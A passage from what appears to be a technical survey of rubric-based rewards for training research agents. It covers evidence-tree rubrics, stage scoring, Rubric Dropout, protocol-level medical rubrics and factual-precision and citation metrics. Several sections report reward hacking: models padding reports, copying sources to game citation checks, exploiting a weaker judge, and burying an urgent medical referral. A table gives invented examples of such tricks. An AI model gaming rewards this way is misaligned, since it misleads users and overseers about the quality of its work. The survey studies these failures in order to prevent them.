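All the methods so far start with a question and work out what a good report on it should contain. A broad question leaves a lot of room for guessing. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, reverse the order, much as DeepDive does for short answers. (They are a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who built ConvSearch-R1.)

Their program starts with a topic from Wikipedia or from a collection of scientific papers. A language model splits the topic into up to six sub-questions, then splits those again. The program keeps only the sub-questions for which it can find supporting documents. The resulting "evidence tree" averages about 55 nodes. A model then selects about five of the most specific sub-questions and merges them step by step into one research question, with a rubric of about seven criteria. For street lamps, one branch might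 lead from running costs to electricity use and then to the effect of dimming, and the final question would be broad enough to include that effect.

About 58% of the criteria are factual, and the judge sees their supporting documents when it scores a report. The others concern reasoning, such as whether the report draws a comparison. GPT-5.1 checked every question and rubric, revised 91.5% of them and rejected 7.9%.

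Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward that was half rubric score, with the rest for format, citations and searching. Its average on ScholarQA-CS2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench rose from 60.8 to 68.3 in 140 steps. DR Tulu reached 68.2 after 1,900 steps and nearly seven times as many rollouts. (That is an intermediate version, and the finished DR Tulu averages 69.8 on the same three benchmarks.)

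They attribute the speed to better rubrics. To test this, they kept the questions and replaced only the rubrics, training each version for 75 steps:

| Rubric | ScholarQA-CS2 | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 79.5 | 64.8 | 38.0 | 60.8 |
| Evidence tree | 85.1 | 74.2 | 41.9 | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, without GPT-5.1's revisions | 83.8 | 73.2 | 39.9 | 65.6 |
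| Model without sources | 83.2 | 70.4 | 40.7 | 64.8 |
| Model with search results | 80.6 | 72.1 | 37.3 | 63.3 |

The tree's rubrics did best, but rubrics from a model without sources gave 4.0 of the 6.3 points. Much of the speed must therefore come from something other than the tree's rubrics, such as the questions or the training settings. Zhu and colleagues used twice DR Tulu's learning rate and twice as many rollouts per step. The comparison also favours the tree because the questions were written to match its rubrics, an advantage it would lose on questions from real users.

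In the last two rows, search results made the rubrics 1.5 points worse, whereas in DR Tulu's ablation they improved the rubrics by 1.1 points on average. A single search on a broad question may return passages about only one part of it, which would make the criteria precise but too focused on that part. These differences between single runs are small, so it is still unclear whether search results help.

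StepFun also writes the rubric before the question. A model drafts a summary of a hidden task and a set of criteria, and labels each criterion as an explicit requirement, an implicit requirement or a fault. It then writes the user's request from the criteria and labels the criteria again. If any label has changed, the program discards the example. This should catch a request that omits something the rubric treats as explicit. Unlike the evidence tree, this procedure doesn't tie each criterion to documents, so it checks whether the rubric fits the request but not whether the rubric's facts are right.

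### Can one score per report teach an agent to search?

Like an outcome reward, DR Tulu's rubric score depends only on the end result, so it penalises good searches that lead to a bad report. DR Tulu therefore adds a separate reward for searching: the number of searches divided by three, capped at 1. This stops the agent from writing everything from memory, but it rewards pointless queries as much as good ones.

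Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, score the work in stages. Their agent first imitates a larger model that divides its work into planning, research, reviewing the evidence and answering. During reinforcement learning, a judge model compares the rollouts on a question, writes criteria for each stage and gives every stage a score R between 0 and 1. The return for stage k also includes the later stages:

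Gₖ = Rₖ + Σ λₖⱼRⱼ, summed over the later stages j.

The weights λ determine how much credit a stage gets for what follows it. GRPO then compares the returns for each stage separately. Suppose one rollout researches street lamps carefully but writes a poor report, and another searches carelessly but writes well. With every λ set to 0.5 for illustration, the results are

| Stage | Scores | Returns | Advantages |
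|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.8 and 0.4 | 1.75 and 1.15 | +1 and −1 |
| Research | 0.9 and 0.3 | 1.40 and 0.90 | +1 and −1 |
| Review | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.80 and 0.90 | −1 and +1 |
| Answer | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.40 and 0.60 | −1 and +1 |

Scoring only the answer would give the whole first rollout −1, including its good research. Stage scores reinforce that research and still penalise the writing. However, the judge must then assess the quality of the research without a reference answer, and any errors in that assessment directly affect how the agent learns to search.

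RubricEM also trains the model to write advice after an attempt that it can use in later ones. Together, the two methods raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter agent from 49.2 to 55.5 on HealthBench, ResearchQA, DeepResearch Bench and ResearchRubrics. DR Tulu reached 53.6 on the same four benchmarks after 1,900 steps, but it started from 46.0, so it gained more than RubricEM (7.6 points versus 6.3). RubricEM's higher final score is therefore due to its better starting point, at least in this comparison.

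A controlled experiment is more favourable to stage scores. Li and colleagues trained copies of the same model for 600 steps. One copy used only DR Tulu's type of reward, and the others added stage scores, self-written advice, or both. Each addition alone improved the average score, and the two together improved it most. The tests used only 100 questions per benchmark, so small differences between the versions mean little.

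A model can still learn some search skills from one score per report, as DR Tulu's gains on short-answer tests suggest. RubricEM, which uses stage scores, improved from 37.0% to 53.0% on DeepSearchQA, which also tests search. These gains are hard to explain by better writing alone.

During DR Tulu's training, the team ran out of credit for its web search service, which then returned only errors for an extended period. The agent still improved during this time, which suggests that searching was only part of what it learned. It could still search scientific papers, but much of the improvement may have come from making better use of what it found.

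StepFun's agent also received a single reward at the end of each report, though PPO's second network can in principle assign different advantages to different steps. The agent scored 61.42 on ResearchRubrics, close to the 61.5 that Li and colleagues list for Gemini Deep Research. But its training also included a long intermediate stage on planning, searching and writing, as well as imitation of complete research tasks, so the score doesn't show how much the checklist contributed.

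### What a fixed list leaves out

A report can satisfy every criterion and still be wrong about something that no criterion covers. To measure how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues took reports on 750 questions, changed three to five facts in each, such as names and dates, and checked whether the original scored higher than the altered copy. Evidence-tree rubrics failed to favour the original in 6.1% of pairs, and rubrics written from search results failed in 13.2%. The difference strongly supports using criteria backed by documents. But the test was fairly easy because each altered report had several errors, and a single wrong date would presumably go undetected more often.

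A fixed list may also stop being useful during training. Zhu and colleagues found that training for more than about one pass through their 9,000 questions brought no further benefit and could make the agent worse. With 18,000 questions, the average rose to 69.4 after 280 steps. DR Tulu kept improving over many passes through a set of about the same size. New criteria may have helped, since they give the agent more to learn from a question it has already seen. However, the two agents' training differed in many other ways, and no experiment compares fixed and changing rubrics over the same number of passes on DeepRubric's questions.

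An updated checklist can still have omissions, because DR Tulu's new criteria have to distinguish between reports the agent has already written. Suppose the town's lamps stand next to a nature reserve where the law restricts bright lighting. If the first search doesn't find this restriction and none of the eight reports mentions it, no criterion will cover it, and a report that recommends the brightest lamps can still earn full marks.

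## Reports that gain coverage without becoming more correct

An agent can raise its rubric score by writing better reports or by finding easier ways to satisfy the criteria. Coverage hacking means raising the score without making the reports more correct or more useful. To detect it, a developer needs a second measure that isn't used in training, such as a separate set of expert criteria. If the training score rises while the second measure stays flat or falls, coverage hacking is the likely explanation, though there are others to rule out.

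### What else the scores could mean

If a longer report scores higher on both coverage and usefulness to readers, the added breadth is a real improvement. How much breadth is useful depends on the reader. Someone reviewing every known method in a field wants the obscure ones included, but a town council deciding about street lamps doesn't want a long section on types of bulb.

Judge models also make mistakes before any training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that a constant bias in a judge only shifts its scores up or down. It can't make an independent score fall while the training score rises. Errors turn into hacking when the agent learns to cause them. (The independent judge's errors may also change as the agent's writing changes, so it is worth reading some of the reports too.)

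A third possibility is that the model does meet the rubric's criteria, but the criteria themselves are wrong. One training question in *Rubric Dropout* is how likely a die is to show a number that is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. The answer is 1/2, yet one criterion requires at least four numbered sections with headings.

To find the cause, the developer can have a stronger judge or a careful person grade the same reports against the same criteria. If many criteria turn out to be unmet, the agent has learned to satisfy the training judge. If the criteria are met but the reports are no better, the problem is in the criteria or in how the reward adds them up.

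### Cheap ways to earn points

The invented passages below could all appear in the report on street lamps from the previous section:

| Form | Passage | Criterion it might satisfy | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a topic | "Uncertainty in the figures is an important consideration." | Explains which figures are uncertain | Identifies no figure |
| Asserting a fact without a source | "LEDs would cut the lamps' electricity use by about half." | States that LEDs would cut electricity use by about half | The agent guessed, and the council can't check it |
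| Hedging | "The council should replace the lamps now, although waiting may be the better choice." | Ends with a recommendation | Recommends both options |
| Padding | "The first street lamps burned oil. Gas lamps came later." | Covers the topic thoroughly | True but useless to the council |
| Restating likely criteria | "This report carefully weighs the purchase cost against lifetime savings." | Compares the purchase cost with the savings | Announces a comparison that never comes |
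| Copying | "Our customers typically save 60% on energy", word for word from a manufacturer's page, with a citation | Cited sources support the claims | Says little about this town's lamps |

Shao and colleagues mention in their work on DR Tulu that an agent can copy retrieved text verbatim to maximise citation precision. DR Tulu's citation reward uses a judge to check whether each cited snippet is relevant to the claim and supports it, and a copied sentence passes both checks easily. They give copying as an example of what a negative criterion could suppress, but they don't report how often it happened.

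### How group comparisons reinforce them

GRPO magnifies small score differences within a group, so even a slight gain from a passage that is easy to write matters. If four reports on street lamps have otherwise equal scores and one earns half credit for the sentence about uncertainty, that report gets an advantage of +1.73.

Passages that are easy to write also turn up more often than good analysis. Suppose the agent explains the uncertain figures properly in 2% of its reports and writes the empty sentence in 25%. About 15% of groups of eight reports will then contain at least one proper explanation, while 90% will contain the empty sentence at least once. Training therefore has many more chances to reinforce the sentence. If the judge gives both full credit, a proper explanation gets no extra reward once every report has the sentence, so further training does nothing to replace the sentence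 with an explanation.

A trick that works on a generic criterion spreads even faster. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary because this satisfies "well-organized" whatever the content.

### Checking the training judge against a stronger one

Yang and colleagues (not the team that created HotpotQA) measured this effect in Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with GRPO on medical and science questions from RubricHub, a collection of prompts with rubrics averaging nearly 30 criteria. The models had no search tool, so the study did not test web research.

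GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, each scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions that had their own rubrics. The medical models answered 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions, and the science models answered 368 ResearchQA questions. Yang and colleagues didn't use Claude for every training rollout because it costs about 20 times as much to run.

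For the 8-billion-parameter medical model, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. The science model's score from the stronger judge fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

By then, the training judge accepted 89.5% of the criteria on the science questions and the stronger judge accepted 46.0%. Nearly all the disagreements were over criteria that only the training judge accepted, and the reverse happened in only 0.1% of cases. The late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Every late science answer also reached the length limit, so part of the drop may come from answers being cut off before their conclusions.

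### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

The remedy in the paper, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of the criteria at each training step. The reward is

r = Σ mₖwₖvₖ / Σ mₖwₖ,

with weights wₖ and verdicts vₖ as before, and mₖ equal to 1 if criterion k stays and 0 if it goes. All the rollouts on a question share the same selection, because GRPO would otherwise compare answers scored on different criteria. The judge still checks the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judging cost.

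Suppose report P beats its rivals on one criterion of weight 3, and report Q beats them on three criteria of weight 1 each. Both lead by 3 points on the full rubric. If dropout keeps each criterion with 50% probability, both lead by 1.5 points on average, but P's lead disappears half the time and Q's only one time in eight. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a trick on a single criterion less reliable than the reward for an equal lead spread over several criteria, though no smaller on average. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation. By the same reasoning, dropout should be less effective against a template that satisfies many criteria at once.

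The table shows the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600:

| Model | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |
| 4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout never lowered the score, and the science gains for the larger models are substantial. The medical gains are much less certain. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout, the score was 23.1%, down from 26.2% the first time and no better than the run without dropout. Nearly all the other results come from single runs.

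Dropout also slowed the decline but did not stop it. With 50% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Results were similar in a longer run of two passes through the training data, where the model trained with dropout still scored higher.

The gains were largest on criteria that require analysis. On the science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout satisfied 55.9% of the criteria asking for a comparison, against 41.9% without dropout. On criteria asking for examples, it satisfied 63.4% with dropout and 59.5% without. Both versions satisfied only 0.5% of the criteria asking for citations, which shows how different this task is from writing a research report.

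Removing 60% of the criteria gave a medical score of 27.7%, slightly below the score without dropout. Yang and colleagues also tried their version of POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ. It scored 27.0%, the lowest of the medical runs at this size. They suggest that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

Rubrics often state one requirement in several ways. If two criteria are equivalent, removing each independently with a probability of 50% removes both only a quarter of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of model and subject. The largest gain (25.9% against 23.1%) was for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which had two runs with each method. That gain compares the later runs. In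 the earlier runs, block dropout was 1.1 points worse.

### Higher coverage, worse medical advice

A stronger judge that applies the same kind of rubric can still miss what the rubric leaves out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used different criteria for its independent measure. The researchers used GRPO to train separate Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters for medicine, science, dialogue and writing. Each model wrote a single answer without searching, so this wasn't web research either.

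For medicine, the coverage measure used HealthBench's criteria for each question. The independent measure, appropriateness, used HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. The appropriateness criteria check whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both measures. On the appropriateness criteria, it matched physicians' verdicts nearly as well as physicians matched one another (0.62 against 0.65 on an F1 measure), but it was clearly worse on those about complex responses.

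When the reward was an ordinary weighted sum, the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8-billion-parameter model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. These figures are averages over three training runs, which makes them more reliable than most of the results in *Rubric Dropout*.

In one test, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model's 10,890-character reply failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long answer. Two judge models given no rubric also preferred the untrained medical model, one in 66% and the other in 94% of the pairs on which it reached a clear verdict.

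### Testing a reward by editing answers

The researchers found the incentive for this behaviour before they trained anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
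| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, replacing an answer's key advice with the name of one specific item raises its score by about 6 points. Naming only the topic earned no credit, so the emptiest passage in the street-lamp examples might not earn any from this judge. Naming "dimming after midnight" without saying what it would save might still earn some.

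Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for raised scores far more, by 22.7 points in medicine and 10.8 in science. In science, naming an item added no points. A check for false or meaningless sentences wouldn't catch padding that is correct and relevant.

### Protocol-level rubrics

The proposed remedy sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the steps a doctor would take. Before training, a language model assigns every criterion to a group and rewrites each group as one description. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group fail. An answer earns a group's full weight if it meets all the requirements and avoids that error, and otherwise earns nothing for the group.

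For example, a patient who has been in a car accident asks about neck and abdominal pain. The original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. The grouped version has four parts:

| Group | Weight | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | 25% |
| Possible causes | 118 | 51% |
| Examinations and tests | 36 | 15% |
| Clear communication | 20 | 9% |

Under the ordinary sum, an answer that misses a criterion of weight 10 loses 4% of the reward. If that criterion belongs to the emergency group, the answer now loses 25%. But the groups can still compensate for one another, because an answer that fails the whole emergency group can earn the other 75%.

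Grouping also makes the value of a single fact depend on whether the model meets the group's other requirements. Suppose a group has four requirements and the model meets each of the other three 30% of the time, independently. Meeting the fourth then completes the group only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If the model meets each of the others 90% of the time, meeting the fourth completes the group 73% of the time. This resembles CaRR's connectivity check, which gives no credit for facts unconnected to the answer.

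For the 4-billion-parameter medical model, the results were:

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
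| Protocol-level rubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the average answer by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. These results are good evidence that how a reward combines criteria matters.

The evidence for the particular remedy is weaker. Asking the judge for one overall score from 1 to 10 worked just as well in medicine and needed no groups. The protocol-level rubric also still fails the test for coverage hacking, though the problem is smaller, with coverage rising by 8.4 points and appropriateness falling by 17.3.

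Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model gave a better compromise. With a moderate penalty, the protocol-level version scored 30.5 on coverage and 48.0 on appropriateness. A stronger penalty returned appropriateness almost to its starting level but removed most of the coverage gain.

Training the model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, did better still. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, and it matched the protocol-level version on HealthBench. But it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, where the protocol-level version lost almost nothing. So choosing answers by their rubric scores doesn't necessarily make a model worse. The damage in this experiment came from optimising the score over hundreds of steps.

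### Other subjects, and the case for breadth

To compare subjects, the researchers scored answers on four general criteria, including whether the answer addresses the main request first and avoids needless material. The table shows the change from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model:

| Subject | Weighted sum | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
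| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved under both rewards, so a weighted sum doesn't always lead to coverage hacking. The researchers leave the reason open.

The science result is the most relevant to research reports and the hardest to interpret. Coverage on ResearchQA rose from 51.8 to 62.9 with the weighted sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, shown pairs of answers without a rubric, preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 cases, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs where it reached a clear verdict. The trained answers were more complete but much less focused, and the two judges evidently weighed those qualities differently.

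The protocol-level rubric scored 1 to 2 points lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA because its answers sometimes left out less common methods. Those omissions matter to a reader who wants an exhaustive review, so a developer has to decide how much breadth readers want before calling a result like this hacking.

### Evidence from research reports

DR Tulu provides direct, though less conclusive, evidence from an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Shao and colleagues found that the model with the highest training reward didn't necessarily have the highest benchmark scores. They compared the usual version with one that skipped the imitation stage and started reinforcement learning from Qwen3-8B. The second version earned a higher training reward and made many more tool calls, but did much worse on the benchmarks.

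The paper gives several possible reasons. The benchmarks use different rubrics from the training set, and some of those rubrics come from experts. The benchmarks also use different judges, so the agent may have learned to write what GPT-4.1-mini, the training judge, scores highly. A weaker starting model may also write groups of reports that are all poor, so the judge may choose between them based on superficial features.

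This doesn't meet the test for coverage hacking, because the second version's benchmark scores also rose a great deal from their starting point. Within a single run, higher training rewards usually went with better benchmark results. The comparison does show that developers shouldn't use training reward to choose between agents with different starting points.

There is also some evidence that DR Tulu didn't simply pad its reports. Its answer precision on ScholarQA-CS2 rose, which means the reports became more relevant. Its gain on HealthBench is less reassuring, because the models in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also improved on that benchmark while their advice became less appropriate. It would be useful to score DR Tulu's medical answers on the same physician criteria before and after training.

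### How well the remedies have been tested

Developers have proposed several ways to prevent coverage hacking, but the evidence for them varies:

| Remedy | Independent measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing criteria (DR Tulu) | Benchmarks with other rubrics and judges | Up to 2 points better |
| Negative criteria (DR Tulu) | None for quality, only a check for unwanted code | Less code |
| Failure clauses | Physician criteria | 2.3 points better |
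| Rubric Dropout | Stronger judge on new questions | 0 to 7 points better |
| Stronger judge and criteria writer (DR Tulu) | Benchmarks with other rubrics and judges | 1.3 points better |
| Early stopping | Stronger judge or physician criteria, tracked during training | Depends on the measure |

Changing the criteria should make tricks stop working sooner. But DR Tulu favours criteria on which reports differ, and POW3R's poor result suggests that favouring such criteria can be risky. The methods differ, since POW3R reweights a fixed list and DR Tulu keeps replacing part of its list. Testing DR Tulu with randomly chosen criteria would still be worthwhile.

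The evidence for negative criteria in DR Tulu is thin. In the one-question experiment from the previous section, the model had no search tool and the initial rubric had a single criterion, which asked for the first paper on retrieval-augmented generation. Almost any added criterion would have improved that rubric.

A positive criterion can also discourage padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one criterion that rewarded answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with the protocol-level rubric, and coverage didn't fall. These are large gains for a one-sentence criterion, but it is nearly the same as the physician criteria, so they are no longer a fully independent check. The training judge also applied the new criterion badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained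 model's answers that the judge had marked as failing, and rated 52% of those verdicts unjustified.

A stronger judge helps if the agent is exploiting a weaker judge's mistakes, but it helps less if the judge scores each criterion correctly and a worse answer still gets the higher total. In the medical experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself gave the trained model a higher coverage score. Neither of the two 2026 experiments trained with its stronger judge, so they don't show how much reward hacking that would prevent.

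Early stopping looks better than dropout in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter science model reached 67.5% before it declined, 10 points above the late average with 50% dropout. That peak slightly overstates the model's performance because it is the best of about 30 evaluations. Dropout could still protect against stopping too late, since a developer needs regular checks with the stronger judge to know when to stop.

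The medical experiment had no good stopping point. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved checkpoints, appropriateness under the weighted sum had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50. In DR Tulu's training, by contrast, some benchmark scores looked flat early on and improved with longer training. A developer who watches only one measure could therefore stop far too late or far too early.

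## Combining coverage with checks on truth and citation

Because a report can satisfy its whole rubric and still be wrong elsewhere, a developer has to ask three separate questions: does the report mention what is required, is what it says true, and do its cited sources support it? Suppose the report on street lamps must give the expected energy saving, and the true figure is about 50%. Each of these invented sentences passes only one of the three tests:

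| Sentence | Mentions what is required | True | Supported by its citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "LEDs would cut the lamps' electricity use by 80%", without a citation | yes | no | no |
| "The present lamps date from 1998", without a citation | no | yes | no |
| "The present lamps are made of brass", citing a tourist site that wrongly says so | no | no | yes |

A judge model can check whether a cited page supports a sentence by comparing the two. Checking whether the page is right is harder because the judge needs something more reliable than the page. Most of the rewards below therefore check support and use it as a proxy for truth.

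### Adding, multiplying and grading

Let G be 1 if no sentence in the report is unsupported or contradicted, and 0 otherwise. Let C be the report's coverage, from 0 to 1. The simplest combination is the average, 0.5G + 0.5C. A refusal to answer makes no claims, so it has G = 1 and C = 0 and scores 0.50. A thorough report with C = 0.9 and one unsupported sentence scores only 0.45. The product G × C gives both a score of 0, which removes the reward for refusing but also gives the thorough report no credit for its coverage.

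CaRR's condition that the answer be correct is the same kind of gate, but it applies to one short answer, while a report may have a hundred sentences that all need support. If each sentence has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, then G is 1 for 82% of reports with 10 sentences, 55% of those with 30 and 13% of those with 100. Any reward that includes G therefore favours short reports. With 200 sentences per report, all eight reports in a group would have a G of 0 in 87% of groups, and the product would give GRPO no learning signal from those groups.

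A middle way is to replace G with graded factual precision, P, the share of the report's factual claims that are supported. Here are four reports scored each way. (A refusal has no claims, so its precision is 0/0, which counts as 1 here.)

| Report | G | P | C | (G + C)/2 | G × C | (P + C)/2 | P × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Short and safe | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
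| Thorough, 1 of 50 claims unsupported | 0 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Thorough, 20 of 50 claims unsupported | 0 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

With G, the short report scores highest under both formulas, with an advantage of +1.68 for the average and +1.73 for the product. The two thorough reports tie because bad sentences after the first add no further penalty. With P, the nearly clean thorough report scores highest.

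The careless report still scores higher than the short one, which a town council might not want. A designer can reverse that order by giving precision more weight. Under P³ × C, for example, the careless report scores 0.19 and the short one 0.30, while the nearly clean one still scores 0.85.

A report can raise its graded precision by padding. If the careless report adds 50 obvious, well-sourced facts, P rises to 0.8 and P × C rises from 0.54 to 0.72, so the reward probably also needs a length penalty. Graded precision also counts every claim equally, whether it is the purchase price or the date of a press release.

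### Changing only the reward

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards while keeping the rest of training the same. The team, which is not the one behind RioRAG, trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts. Half the prompts came with documents to answer from, and the rest were open requests from chatbot users. The models didn't search, so the experiment tested only their writing.

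For each prompt, two language models each wrote a rubric, and a third merged the two into one list of required and optional points. Required points make up 0.8 of the coverage score, multiplied by the share of them that the answer includes. Optional points make up the remaining 0.2 but count only if every required point is present. An answer with six of eight required points and all the optional ones therefore scores 0.8 × 6/8 = 0.6.

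The five rewards were

- facts only: G
- generic richness: G + 0.1 × log(1 + F) + 0.1 × V
- facts and rubric: 0.5G + 0.5C
- facts, rubric and preference: 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1V
- rubric only: C

where F is the number of supported sentences, and V is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

The next table gives the results for Qwen first and DeepSeek second. The first three columns of figures are averages over four tests of factual writing. The last two tests differ from the training tasks. CL-bench scores answers against task-specific checklists, and the creative-writing test measures how often a judge prefers the model's text to a fixed competitor's.

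| Reward | Answers with G = 1 | Coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4%, 20.6% | 45.9%, 36.4% | 16.0, 19.4 | 12.6%, 6.4% | 20.8%, 4.6% |
| Facts only | 41.2%, 51.2% | 33.4%, 16.3% | 11.7, 8.6 | 9.0%, 1.7% | 10.8%, 1.6% |
| Generic richness | 30.8%, 49.6% | 41.8%, 22.3% | 19.9, 8.9 | 13.1%, 2.5% | 20.6%, 2.4% |
| Facts and rubric | 25.8%, 49.9% | 48.0%, 45.7% | 23.0, 17.3 | 13.5%, 7.5% | 18.0%, 2.8% |
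| Facts, rubric and preference | 27.3%, 38.2% | 49.9%, 46.1% | 24.9, 17.8 | 13.6%, 9.5% | 29.2%, 5.8% |
| Rubric only | 9.7%, 14.9% | 54.6%, 52.8% | 36.0, 34.5 | 15.9%, 9.2% | 37.6%, 5.6% |

Rewarding only factual accuracy roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers made fewer claims and covered less. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues therefore gave a fixed penalty to any answer too short to judge. This keeps the bare refusal in the example above from scoring well, but a short, safe answer just over the minimum length still can.

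The rubric-only reward had the opposite effect. The fall in G for Qwen, from 21.4% to 9.7%, exaggerates the damage, because longer answers have more chances to contain an unsupported claim. If 16 independent claims are all supported 21.4% of the time, each has a 91% chance of being supported. At that rate, 36 claims would all be supported only 3% of the time, which is below the observed 9.7%, so individual claims may have been no less reliable than before. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than G or coverage did.

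The combination of facts, rubric and preference was the only reward that improved G and both outside tests for both models. Without the preference term, creative writing got worse. That term probably helped because it rewards winning comparisons, which the creative-writing test also uses. But the rubric-only reward transferred even better for Qwen and about equally well for DeepSeek. Neither outside test checks whether statements are true, so we can't tell from these results whether the models became more truthful on new kinds of task.

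Some of the figures need care. One of the four factual tests asks for biographies from memory, and Qwen's coverage there fell from 39% to below 5% under every reward, including rubric only. On the other three tests, the facts-only reward lowered coverage just from 48% to 43%, and the combination with preference raised it to 65%. For the DeepSeek model, the paper's results for each test don't fully match its summary table. The figures for facts only and generic richness are swapped, and G is 45% for the combination with preference, not 38%. The overall pattern is the same with either set of figures.

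The experiment also doesn't complete the comparison in the previous table. Wang and colleagues criticise multiplying by G but give no figures for a product reward. They based their generic-richness reward on *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which used graded precision, but replaced the graded term with G. Graded precision looks best in theory, but this experiment didn't test it.

### Citation precision and recall

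Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations support. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, use a version of each that counts claims. A language model splits the report into single claims, and a judge reads the pages cited for each one. Then

citation faithfulness = supported claims / claims with a citation,

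claim groundedness = supported claims / all claims.

Suppose a report makes 40 claims and cites sources for 20 of them, and the sources support 15 of those 20. Its faithfulness is 15/20 = 75% and its groundedness is 15/40 = 37.5%. These figures are close to the averages that Chen and colleagues measured for an OpenAI research agent (74.6% and 37.7%), which suggests that the agent left about half its claims uncited.

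An agent can raise both numbers without doing any more research:

| Change to the report | Faithfulness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 37.5% |
| Remove the five bad citations but keep the claims | 100% | 37.5% |
| Delete the 20 uncited claims | 75% | 75% |
| Add 40 sentences copied from sources, with citations | 92% | 69% |
| Keep one safe claim and delete the rest | 100% | 100% |

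The first change makes the report worse, because readers can no longer find out that the sources don't support those five claims. Deleting uncited claims helps if they were guesses, but it also removes true and useful ones. An agent can also attach ten pages to every claim in the hope that one of them supports it. Measures that count claims don't penalise this, but precision computed over individual citations does, because a claim with ten citations, of which one supports it, scores 10%.

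A coverage term would penalise a report that keeps only a single safe claim, but not one that removes its bad citations, because the required content is still there. To discourage both, a reward needs coverage and something like groundedness, not just faithfulness.

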